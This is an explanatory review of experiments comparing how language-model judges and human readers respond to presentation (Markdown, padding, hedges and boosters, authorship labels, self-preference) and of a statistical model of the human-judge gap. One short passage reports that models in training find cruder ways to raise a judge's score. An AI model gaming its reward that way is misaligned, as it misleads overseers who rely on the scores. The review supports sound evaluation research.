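# How language-model judges and human readers differ over the presentation of the same content

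## What model judges and human checkers do

A model judge is a language model used to score a text or choose the better of two. Developers rely on model judges because language models now write far more than people have time to read. People still check part of the output, and they do not always prefer the same texts as the judges. Part of the disagreement is over presentation, which covers everything about a text that can change while its claims and evidence stay the same, such as length, layout, tone and wording.

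Suppose a manager asks by what percentage sales grew when they went from 80 units to 100. One model answers in a plain paragraph:

> Sales rose 20%, from 80 to 100 units. I'm not certain I divided by the right figure, so the percentage is worth checking before you use it.

Another model answers at greater length:

> **Sales growth analysis**
>
> **Key result:** Sales grew by 20%.
>
> **Breakdown**
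> - Starting level: 80 units
> - Final level: 100 units
> - Net increase: 20 units
>
> **Conclusion:** The figures clearly demonstrate strong growth of 20%.

Both answers make the same mistake (20 is a quarter of 80, so the rise is 25%). A model judge that missed the error would probably pick the formatted one. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the markup for headings, bullets and bold type. Four of the judges chose Markdown in 73% to 97% of pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, in 53%. Two people who read the same pairs chose it 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

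Neither figure measures which version would help a person find the mistake sooner, and asking people which answer they like would not settle that either. The plain answer has an advantage because it states doubt about the division itself, but the formatted answer lists the numbers, which might help a reader who redoes the calculation.

### How a model judge works

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, describe a judge as a function with two inputs, an instruction and the text or texts to judge. The instruction contains the original request, the form the verdict should take and any extra guidance. The judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation, and a program extracts the score or choice from it.

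A model judge's instructions are usually a few lines of ordinary English. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives a rating from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", with its reasoning before the number. The guide's prompt for comparing two answers lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. Clarity depends partly on presentation, and a longer answer will often look deeper, so some of what looks like bias in a judge may be the judge following its instructions.

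Pointwise judging scores one text at a time, and pairwise judging chooses between two. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring with jobs that need an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution. The choice matters for presentation because a pairwise judge has to find some difference to decide on, and when two answers are about equally good, layout is one of the few differences left. Soumik's judges could call a tie, but four of the five did so in only 3% or 4% of 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a standard set of paired answers with human labels. The human labels were ties in 24% of those comparisons.

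Many judges also work from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Soumik's rubric had five (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth), each scored from 1 to 5. The judge gave its verdict separately, so it could in principle choose the answer with the lower total. In the systems that *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) covers, one component writes the criteria for each task and a judge applies them. The paper's own judge can also run Python code to check mechanical constraints instead of estimating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges treat the levels of a rubric like the options in a multiple-choice question and favour some of them because of their position in the list.

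A reference answer can help much more. Chen and colleagues asked judges whether the final answer in a long piece of model reasoning was correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 60% of the time unaided and 89% with reference material.

### What people use the verdicts for

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the firm's GDPval-AA v2.1 benchmark, which ranks models on 220 work tasks. The models submit their work as files, and a panel of judges compares the results two at a time. The wins and losses determine each model's Elo rating, the kind of rating used in chess.

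It isn't clear how badly presentation distorts such rankings. Remeli and Hardt (2026) found in *Correct Looks Better* that, on questions with known answers, rankings built from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and that judges gave style more weight than factuality. These results may be compatible. When a question has a right answer, the judge can compare correctness as well as style. A ranking of models also averages over many pairs, so a layout habit that all the models share would cancel out.

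**Supplying a training reward.** In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each response, and training adjusts it to earn higher rewards. A program can often check mathematics or code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that, for open-ended tasks, a model judge can assess each criterion in a rubric, and the training system combines the results into one reward. The paper's full title describes this kind of training as "robust to erroneous rewards". Random errors should average out over many samples, but a consistent bias towards one presentation is more worrying because it pushes the model in the same direction at every step.

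Models in training can also find cruder ways to raise a judge's score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) prompts its judge to give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds rules against attempts to manipulate the judge, based on patterns seen in early experiments.

**Filtering before people look.** *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* (InfoQ, April 2026) describes a tool that has several models review each proposed code change. The models look for bugs, then check one another's findings to remove false alarms before a developer sees the results. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

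Mathematicians use filters too. *QED* (2026), which presents a system for proving open problems, reports that a model verifier passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs and that experts accepted all 17. This result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were good.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, explain why such false rejections need a separate measure. If only 20 of 1,000 candidate solutions are valid, a filter that rejects everything is 98% accurate but useless. A filter that keeps 19 of the valid solutions and rejects 90% of the invalid ones is only about 90% accurate, but it leaves experts 117 candidates to read, about six for each valid solution found. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid solutions that can be lost and reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

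If a filter marks down cautious wording, it removes sound but hedged answers before a person reads them, and readers may not notice that the remaining answers were selected for confidence. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rank 600 research ideas, then rank them again after the text was restyled. The restyling changed 4.6% of the places in the top 5 and 15.9% of those in the top 30.

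### Preference, perceived clarity and verification accuracy

Preferring a text, finding it clear, and being able to tell that it is wrong are separate things, though discussions of "human judgement" often conflate them.

Preference is the easiest judgement to collect. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a person had written and a model had edited, compared with 27% to 28% each for purely human and purely model-written ones. Perceived clarity requires a rating rather than a choice. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 experts to rate passages from research papers alongside versions polished by GPT-3.5, with separate ratings for clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement. The experts found the polished versions clearer and more exciting overall, but expressed negative attitudes towards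 language models in their comments.

Verification accuracy is how often a checker correctly says whether an output is right or wrong. Checkability, its formal counterpart, also requires the checker to resist wrong answers written to persuade. Measuring verification accuracy requires outputs already known to be right or wrong. Stated preferences are a poor substitute, partly because people choosing between answers don't read them as a checker would. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used a mouse-tracking interface to follow annotators' reading and found that they tend to skip the later part of responses. They also seemed more interested in confirming the quality of the answer they chose than in looking for faults in the one they rejected. Annotators who read this way could easily miss an error in the last paragraph of an answer they like.

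Two readers, or two models, can agree on one of these measures and differ on another. For example, two colleagues might both prefer the formatted sales report and call it clear, while only one of them redoes the division. In Chen and colleagues' correctness test, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same when given reference material, at 83% and 82%. Those scores gave little indication of how well the models would rank scientific surveys by the quality of their content, where Qwen3-Max matched the human order for 73% of pairs and GPT-5.2 for only 23%.

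A model reviewer's comments on the writing are also a poor guide to whether the writing affected its score. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had models review papers rewritten in more and less confident wording. The reviews were more positive about the presentation of the confident versions, but changes in those comments had almost no correlation (0.04) with changes in the overall score.

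### Indifference, strength and reversal

When a model judge and a person differ over presentation, one may have a preference and the other none. Both may prefer the same presentation, but one more strongly. Or they may prefer opposite presentations, which is a reversal.

If readers don't mind whether an answer has headings, a judge that favours headings does them little direct harm, although it may pick an answer with worse content because it has headings. If readers like some headings but the judge rewards more, training can keep adding them after readers have had enough. If readers dislike headings but the judge rewards them, even the first heading added raises the score and makes the text worse for readers.

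Soumik's Markdown figures show how hard it can be to tell which case applies. The human figure of 57% comes from 60 verdicts by two annotators, one of them Soumik, and the two agreed on barely more than half the pairs. An even split is well within the sampling error. The data don't show a reversal, and they can't establish whether people are indifferent to the formatting or like it slightly.

An average can hide a reversal in preference between two model judges. Soumik's style score runs from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always Markdown). GPT-4o scored +0.10 overall but −0.45 on creative writing, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.40. This reversal is based on ten questions, so it needs some caution.

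These percentages also don't measure how strong a preference is. A judge with a slight but perfectly consistent preference for Markdown would choose it in 100% of pairs with equal content. A better test is how much substance a judge will give up for style. Ji and colleagues paired strong ideas in plain wording with weak ideas in persuasive wording. Four general-purpose judges gave the strong idea the higher score 55% of the time on average, with ties counted as failures. Results varied widely between judges. Depending on how much background literature the judge received, Qwen3.5-4B scored the strong idea higher 85% to 94% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 1% to 25% of the time.

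A judge and a person may prefer the same text even though the person finds errors in it less reliably. If a study records only preferences, this counts as agreement. Even a study of preferences alone needs a statistical model of the gap between human and model scores to separate taste from quality across thousands of unmatched answers.

### Whether two texts really have the same content

The cleanest way to study presentation is with a matched pair, two texts meant to carry the same content in different presentations. Their content may still differ. The two sales answers at the start are not a proper matched pair, because the plain one warns that the division may be wrong and the formatted one adds the judgement that growth is "strong".

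Confidence is especially hard to vary without changing the content. Researchers usually vary it with hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", which weaken a claim, and boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", which strengthen it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers under rules that fixed the scientific content. One of their sample rewrites changes the description of a method from "while preserving" a paper's content to "while seeking to preserve" it, which a reader could fairly take as a weaker claim.

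The first two checks measured similarity. One turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with that of the closest passage in the rewrite. The other, TF-IDF, compares the words and word pairs in the two texts, giving more weight to distinctive ones. Every set of rewrites scored above 0.99 on both, where 1 means identical. High scores don't rule out factual changes, since changing "20%" to "25%" in a long passage would hardly move either number.

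AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency, is more demanding because it estimates whether one text supports the statements in the other. High-confidence rewrites scored 0.965 and low-confidence ones 0.895. Deleting the hedges and boosters raised the low-confidence score to 0.935, so those words account for a bit over a third of its distance from a perfect score. The rest could come from altered content or from the measure's sensitivity to harmless rewording.

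People can check directly for altered content. Two annotators checked a sample of Ji and colleagues' restyled ideas and judged that about 93% kept their scientific substance, but only 87.5% of the most heavily hyped versions did. This is worrying because the pairs that differ most in style, where one would expect the clearest effect, are also the most likely to differ in content.

A model asked to change one attribute of a text often changes others too, and GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos. If a judge rewards clean spelling, a researcher who compares the original with the rewrite will mistake that reward for an effect of the attribute being studied. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this by having a model change the attribute and then change it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other, and because both have had their typos corrected, the effect of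 the spelling cancels out.

The method provably gives an unbiased estimate if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. That seems reasonable for typos but is harder to believe for hedging, because making a text more cautious tends to add words and making it more confident tends to remove them. The two rewrites would then still differ in length, and some judges reward length itself.

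## Experiments that show the same content to models and people

The most direct way to find out whether model judges and people respond differently to presentation is to give both the same matched texts. Model verdicts are cheaper than human ones, so these experiments usually have plenty of model verdicts but often depend on very few human readers: two in Soumik's Markdown test, nine in a study of hedges and boosters, and six for each kind of text in a study of writing by people and models.

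### Markdown against plain prose

The human figure of 57% in Soumik's test is the average of two volunteers, one who picked Markdown in 63% of pairs and one who picked it in 50%. They chose the answer they would prefer to read and use. Four of the five model judges picked Markdown more often than the human average, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The analysis excludes a third volunteer, who picked the first answer every time. Because Soumik had shuffled the order, that volunteer's choices split into 14 for Markdown and 16 for prose.

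The raw percentages are slightly misleading because the judges could call a tie, while the two annotators always chose a side. Llama 3.3-70B chose Markdown in 73% of pairs and prose in only 3%, and called the rest ties. With ties excluded, it chose Markdown 96% of the time, about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o's rate rises from 53% to 57%, which is the human average.

Soumik calculates a margin of about 13 points either side of the human figure. Even at the top of that range, 70%, the human figure would be well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%. The margin accounts only for chance in 60 verdicts, not for the choice of readers. The two readers barely agreed with each other, so their verdicts give little idea of how a third would choose.

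The annotators and the judges also received the answers in slightly different forms. The annotators saw Markdown rendered as headings, bullets and bold type, which let a person scan an answer quickly. Soumik describes this as matching the judges' input, but a text model receives the markup as characters, including the asterisks and hash signs.

The judges' preference for Markdown also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had the highest possible style score, +1.00, on mathematics, but scored +0.25 and 0.00 on creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may help with technical answers, which would make some of the judges' preference reasonable. Checking this would require human verdicts for each subject, and 30 pairs spread over five subjects are too few.

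Given the size of the gap, four of the judges probably give formatting more weight than many readers do, though the test doesn't show a reversal. The test had two readers, and fifty would be better.

### Padding and missing content

Length is harder to test than layout because a longer answer often contains more information. Soumik therefore built two sets of pairs. In one, a model expanded 50 short answers with elaboration but no new facts, taking them from 64 words to 178 on average. In the other, Soumik cut 25 full answers from about 485 words to about 182, so the longer version was more complete. A judge that assesses content should choose the longer text only in the second set, while a judge biased toward length should choose it in both.

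| Reader | Chose Markdown | Chose Markdown, ties left out | Padding score | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 97% | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 90% | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 83% | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 96% | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 57% | −0.04 | 96% |
| Two annotators | 57% | 57% | not tested | not tested |

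The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. All five judges could identify a complete answer, but three of them also favoured padding. Only Claude Sonnet 4 tended to choose the shorter text.

That lean is small, since a score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50. It turned slightly positive when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26 under the same prompt. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the model-written "expansion" was also shorter than the original answer. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, which is the right way to measure a preference for length, but the longer text in them is the unpadded one. Saying that Claude Sonnet 4 dislikes padding therefore somewhat overstates the result.

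The length pairs show that "model judges prefer longer answers" is too simple, even for the handful of models Soumik tested in spring 2025. No people read the pairs, so the results can't show that people and models differ.

### Hedges and boosters in short answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests even older judges (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models), but it remains useful because people also did part of the task.

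The EMBER benchmark starts with 2,000 model answers to factual questions, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added a hedge or a booster to each answer, using the twenty most common of each in model output, and annotators tidied the wording. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the model's answer, and classified that version as correct or incorrect.

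Hedges changed many of the judges' verdicts, even though they don't affect whether an answer matches the reference. Of the answers GPT-4 had got right, GPT-4o as judge accepted 92.7% in their plain wording and 73.7% with hedges. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Boosters lowered acceptance much less, by 1.5 percentage points with GPT-4o and 4.9 with Llama-3-8B. GPT-4-turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more of the correct answers with hedges (88.5%) than without them (86.5%).

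Most judges also rejected more wrong answers when the answers contained hedges. Llama-3-8B caught 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers in plain wording and 87.2% with hedges. The judge was marking down hedged answers in general, including some that were wrong, so its judgement had not improved.

Another part of the benchmark has 823 instructions, each with a right and a wrong response, and the judge must pick the right one. GPT-4o did so 93.3% of the time when neither response had a hedge or booster, and 88.3% when only the right one had a hedge. Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected by chance. Putting a booster in the right response instead lowered accuracy less, to 90.9% for GPT-4o. These judges picked the right response most often when it was unmarked, less often when it had a booster, and least often when it had a hedge, so they didn't simply reward confidence.

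The hedging penalty was large enough to overturn a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. With hedges added to GPT-4o's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

Nine people did the question-answering task on 100 of the items, three for each version. They were right 87.3% of the time with no markers and with boosters, and 87.0% of the time with hedges, a difference of one verdict out of the 300 given for each version.

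If hedges had made people reject many more answers, both right and wrong, their overall accuracy would have fallen noticeably, because right answers outnumber wrong ones in the benchmark by more than five to one. If people had reacted to hedges as GPT-4o did, their accuracy would have fallen by about ten points.

Even with only nine people, this is decent evidence that people were steadier than most of the judges on this task. But steadiness was easy here, because graders had the reference answer, "Watson" and "Crick", in front of them and only had to check whether the names matched. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* gives no evidence about readers without a reference, who have to decide how far to trust the sentence and may well take a hedge as a warning.

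The judges' decisions are also partly defensible. One of the hedges is a refusal to give a definitive answer, placed just before the answer, and a strict grader might treat this as no answer at all. However, the human graders accepted answers that contained phrases of the same kind.

The markers affected most judges but not people, though the two groups did not have opposite preferences. The 2024 numbers are not a sound guide to current judges, because the larger models in the study were generally less affected. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the same kind of wording more recently by rewriting research papers to change how confident they sounded.

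### Advertisements, abstracts and film summaries

Researchers can compare a whole text by a person with one by a model about the same thing, rather than changing one feature of a text. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) did this with 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries. Five models wrote the competing texts and then chose between the versions.

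The human and model texts are poorly matched for films and better matched for products and papers. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and a model wrote a new description from the list. For papers, the model read the full text and wrote an abstract of about the same length as the original, because without a length limit it wrote two to three times as much. For films, the model received only the title and year, so its summary could differ in content from the human one.

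The models had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review, or a film to buy, rather than say which text was better. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, so only the writing could favour one over the other. Each model saw every pair in both orders.

Thirteen research assistants were given the same choices, with six of them judging each kind of text, and did not know who had written what. They compared the human texts only with those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and could answer that they had no preference.

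| Kind of text | Written by | People chose the model's text | Models chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |

People preferred product descriptions written by humans, while models preferred those written by models. With GPT-4 as the writer, the gap between people and models was 53 points. For GPT-4's abstracts, people and models had the same preference, but the models' was stronger. People were evenly split on GPT-3.5's abstracts, and GPT-3.5's film summaries did about equally well with people and models.

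The human percentages are probably a little too low because the researchers included abstentions in the total. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the raw counts. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, people chose the model's text 94 times and the human text 185 times, and had no preference 42 times. The paper's ratio of 0.29 is 94 divided by the full total of 322. The ratios for the models leave out answers that made no clear choice.

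Without the human abstentions, the 2024 figures for product descriptions are 34% for GPT-3.5 and 30% for GPT-4. People still chose the human text about two times in three, so the reversal remains. The figures for abstracts rise above half, from 46% to 53% for GPT-3.5, and from 60% to 65% for GPT-4, which was already above it. The 2025 percentages differ somewhat from the 2024 ones. If they also count abstentions, excluding those abstentions at the 2024 rates would add three to eight points to the figures for products and abstracts.

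A bigger problem is that only six people made the choices for each kind of text. They made enough choices that chance in the individual choices probably doesn't explain the product result, but six other readers might have leaned less towards the human descriptions, or not at all. Laurito and colleagues recruited their assistants through an online job board and call the human results preliminary.

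Readers can differ a lot from one another. In a much larger study of literary writing, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by expert writers and by models. When the models worked from a prompt, without extra training, the readers with graduate training preferred the human excerpts for quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers clearly preferred the models' excerpts. The general readers also hardly agreed among themselves, with a kappa of only 0.08 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

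The study can't isolate the effect of presentation because the excerpts were not matched in content. It does show that a model judge that favors model prose could disagree with one group of readers and agree with another, so any claim that models and people prefer opposite things needs to specify the group of people.

### Style, authorship and a model's own text

*AI–AI bias* describes its result as potential discrimination against humans. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, raised two doubts about this. The models were not told who had written each text, so they may have been responding to style without recognising an author. The human texts may also have been less polished, in which case quality would explain part of the preference.

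Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that online sellers often hire professionals to write their product descriptions, and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They also count as bias only the part of the models' preference that exceeds people's, so polish that people can appreciate should cancel out. This definition is sensible, but it makes their answer depend on the preferences of the same small group of research assistants. They largely accepted Yu's point about style, saying that the models might be showing a halo effect, in which familiar prose makes the thing it describes seem better. Both sides wanted tests with more human readers.

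Experiments with authorship labels support Yu's reading. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people and 13 models chose between literary passages by Raymond Queneau and by GPT-4 in 30 styles. People chose GPT-4's passage 13.7 points more often when it was falsely labeled as human than when it was labeled correctly. For models, the difference was 34.3 points. Because only the label changes, the content is certain to be the same, whereas in most matched pairs it might differ.

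Both models and people favoured text labelled as human-written, but to different degrees. This result also fits poorly with the idea that models favour other models as authors, because the models rated a text lower when told that a model had written it. In *AI–AI bias*, the models saw no labels and favoured model-written text. The simplest way to reconcile the two results is that the models in *AI–AI bias* preferred the style, regardless of the author, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

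Label effects also vary more than an average suggests. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), which tests recent judges, reports that when the label named a rival model, Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher and Gemini scored a different text 0.28 lower. An experiment with only a few documents could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

If models like the style of model-written text, they might like their own style best. The design of *AI–AI bias* allows a test, because the same five models were both writers and selectors. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices in the public data. For each combination of writer and selector, the reanalysis splits the share of choices that went to the model's text into parts:

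> share = overall average + writer effect + selector effect + own-model premium + noise

The writer effect measures how attractive one model's text is to all selectors, and the selector effect measures how much one model favours model-written text in general. The own-model premium applies only when the same model is both writer and selector. It equals the average share in those cases minus the average share in all other cases.

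Selectors chose their own model's product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 points for their own model. The premium was −1.0 points for abstracts and 5.4 points for films.

To test whether such differences could arise by chance, Żatuchin reassigned which selector counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. For products, 29 of the 120 assignments gave a premium at least as large as the real one. For all three kinds of text combined, the premium was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

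Żatuchin estimates that the test behind this null result would have detected a premium of five points 97% of the time, so a large premium is unlikely, but the test could have missed one of two or three points. The shared preference is far larger. All five selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. The counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, which is a more serious limit.

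The reanalysis also suggests that the original percentages understate the models' preference for model-written prose, because many choices depended on the order of the texts. Each pair appeared in both orders, and in the median of the 27 runs that recorded position, the selector picked the same position both times for 40% of the items. Such choices count once for each side and pull the result towards 50%. Correcting for this would make the reversal on products larger.

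Other tasks do show models favouring their own output. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) describes hiring research by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang showing that models may systematically prefer résumés they generated themselves. The studies Żatuchin reviews have mixed results. In one test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down.

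A judge's preference for its own model's output therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task. Using a different company's model as the judge might remove that preference, but it would not remove a preference that all the models share.

### Why the two readers might differ

Żatuchin cites a 2024 finding by Wataoka and colleagues that language-model judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the model, whoever wrote it. This would explain quite well why the judges share a taste. Models learn from overlapping data, so prose typical of one should be fairly predictable to another, and people have no particular reason to value that predictability.

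There is some evidence that style causes the effect. Żatuchin also cites a 2025 experiment in which rewriting two competing answers into the same style cut judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. The remaining preference must come from something else, and in some cases the judge's own answer was better.

Familiarity doesn't easily explain GPT-3.5's choices. A model's own text should be about as familiar to it as any text can be. But in the 2024 version of their study, Laurito and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose its own product descriptions over human ones 74% of the time, and chose GPT-4's over human ones 89% of the time. GPT-4 may have written better descriptions, but people showed little sign of thinking so. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain Soumik's finding that GPT-4o, which writes a great deal of Markdown, had almost no preference for it.

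A judge may treat the way a text is written as evidence about its content. People often do this too, and it is often reasonable, since a writer who hedges every sentence may well be less sure of the facts. It becomes a mistake when the judge has better evidence. Most of the EMBER judges penalized correct answers for hedging, even though they had been given the reference answer.

In the product choices, both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, so a selector that preferred the item with the model-written description was treating prose as a sign of quality. Sales talk doesn't seem to be the main reason for this preference. Laurito and colleagues noticed that their first prompt produced overstated descriptions, and tried another that didn't ask the model to make the product attractive. With GPT-4's descriptions, the preference changed by three percentage points or less for seven of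 the eight selectors. Llama-3-70B's preference fell from 89% to 79%, but it still strongly favored the model's text.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also cites *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* by Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024), which describes a "beauty bias" towards visually appealing answers, whether or not they are valid. Markdown could work in the same way, as a sign of effort or organisation.

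This explanation accounts for more of the results than familiarity does, but not for the effect of boosters. If judges took confident wording as support, boosters should have helped correct answers, but in most of the EMBER comparisons they hurt them slightly. Perhaps "very confidently" sounds odd in front of a simple fact. Surface signs also influence people, as the authorship labels show, so the difference between judges and people would have to be one of degree.

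Three of Soumik's five model judges favoured padding, and the other two didn't. A person who reads 178 words where 64 would do has wasted time and may resent it, while a model judge has no comparable reason to object. That difference may allow a model to prefer longer text, but it applies to all five judges, so something else, probably training, must produce the preference.

The result for Markdown is even harder to explain this way. Soumik found that models value headings and bullets more than people do, even though this formatting is supposed to save human readers effort and so should matter more to people.

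The effort of reading could account for some of the gap in *AI–AI bias*. Laurito and colleagues describe matching the lengths of the abstracts but not of the product descriptions, and the difference between people and models was 11 to 17 points for abstracts and 37 to 53 for products. If the model-written descriptions were long, people may have tired of reading them, while the models did not. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and people have strong shopping habits. A proper test would give Soumik's padded pairs to people, with a time limit for some readers and none for others.

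## What large sets of human and model preferences show

Public datasets hold hundreds of thousands of human choices between two answers, far more than the matched-pair experiments collected. Researchers can run a model judge on the same pairs and compare its choices with the human ones. But the answers in a pair can differ in content as well as presentation, so researchers have to use statistics to separate the two effects.

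### A formula for the gap between people and judges

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a statistical model called Bridge. It starts from a score that nobody can observe directly, which is how good people find an answer. People's recorded verdicts depend on this score and on chance, so the answer with the higher score usually wins, though not always. The judge has a hidden score of its own, which the researchers assume is related to the human one like this:

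> judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

The feature might be length or the amount of bold type. When the judge compares two answers, the feature is the difference between them, such as how much longer one is. β is how much the judge's score changes when the human score rises by one. γ is the extra credit or penalty the judge gives for the feature, beyond what the human score accounts for. If there are several features, each has its own γ.

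A negative γ for length doesn't mean that the judge dislikes long answers, because the human score already includes whatever people think of length. Suppose that each unit of length adds an amount a to the human score, and that everything else about the answer adds q:

> human score = a × length + q

Putting this into the first formula gives:

> judge's score = β × (a × length + q) + γ × length
>
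> judge's score = (βa + γ) × length + βq

People therefore give length a weight of a, and the judge gives it a weight of βa + γ. The preference reverses when the two weights have opposite signs. If people like length (a > 0) and β is positive, a reversal requires γ to be less than −βa.

Take a = 0.3 and β = 1, so that people mildly like longer answers:

| γ | Judge's weight for length | Compared with people's 0.3 |
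|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.5 | Stronger preference |
| 0 | 0.3 | Same preference |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | Weaker preference |
| −0.3 | 0 | Indifference |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | Reversal |

β matters as well. If it were 2, a γ of −0.5 would leave the judge with a weight of 0.1, and the reversal would disappear. A reader who knows only γ can't tell which of these cases applies.

β and γ are hard to estimate because both the human score and the judge's score are hidden. The judge's score is easier to recover, because a model gives each possible verdict a probability. The researchers read these probabilities from the GPT judges' output and estimated them for the other judges by running each one 50 times per item and counting the verdicts. They then converted the probabilities into a judge's score, rearranged the formula to predict the human score from the judge's score and the features, and chose the β and γ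 that made the recorded human verdicts most likely.

### Longer answers and bold text

Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges and two datasets. BigGen Bench supplied 2,780 responses that people had rated from 1 to 5 against detailed rubrics. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, supplied 5,000 comparisons. They measured 47 features of each answer, merged those that rose and fell together, and put the results on a common scale. Each coefficient below is the γ for one standard deviation of the feature.

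| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Bold text, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | +0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | +0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | +0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | +0.62 |

All six model judges rated longer answers lower than people did on both datasets, and all twelve length coefficients are statistically significant. This contradicts the common view that model judges favor long answers too much.

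By contrast, all six judges favoured bold text more than people did on Chatbot Arena. BigGen Bench showed no sign of this, with coefficients between −0.08 and +0.01. Judges and people did not differ significantly over headers or lists on either dataset. In Soumik's matched pairs, four judges strongly preferred Markdown that combined headings, bullets and bold type, but Bridge's results suggest that these features don't all have the same effect.

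Each coefficient also estimates the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, but long answers usually have more paragraphs and line breaks too. On BigGen Bench, four of the judges favoured both more than people did (+0.16 to +0.35), so the judges' overall penalty for a typical long answer would be smaller than the length coefficient alone suggests.

The published tables give γ without β or people's own weight a, so they can't show whether any of the six judges reverses people's preference. The formula also has no term for noise, meaning variation in the judge's scores that reflects neither people's preferences nor any of the measured features. Because the fit predicts people's choices from the judge's score and the features, a negative γ for length means that people tend to prefer the longer of two answers the judge scores equally. That can happen even when the judge favors length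 exactly as much as people do. If its score is an unreliable guide to people's opinion, length still helps predict what they will choose.

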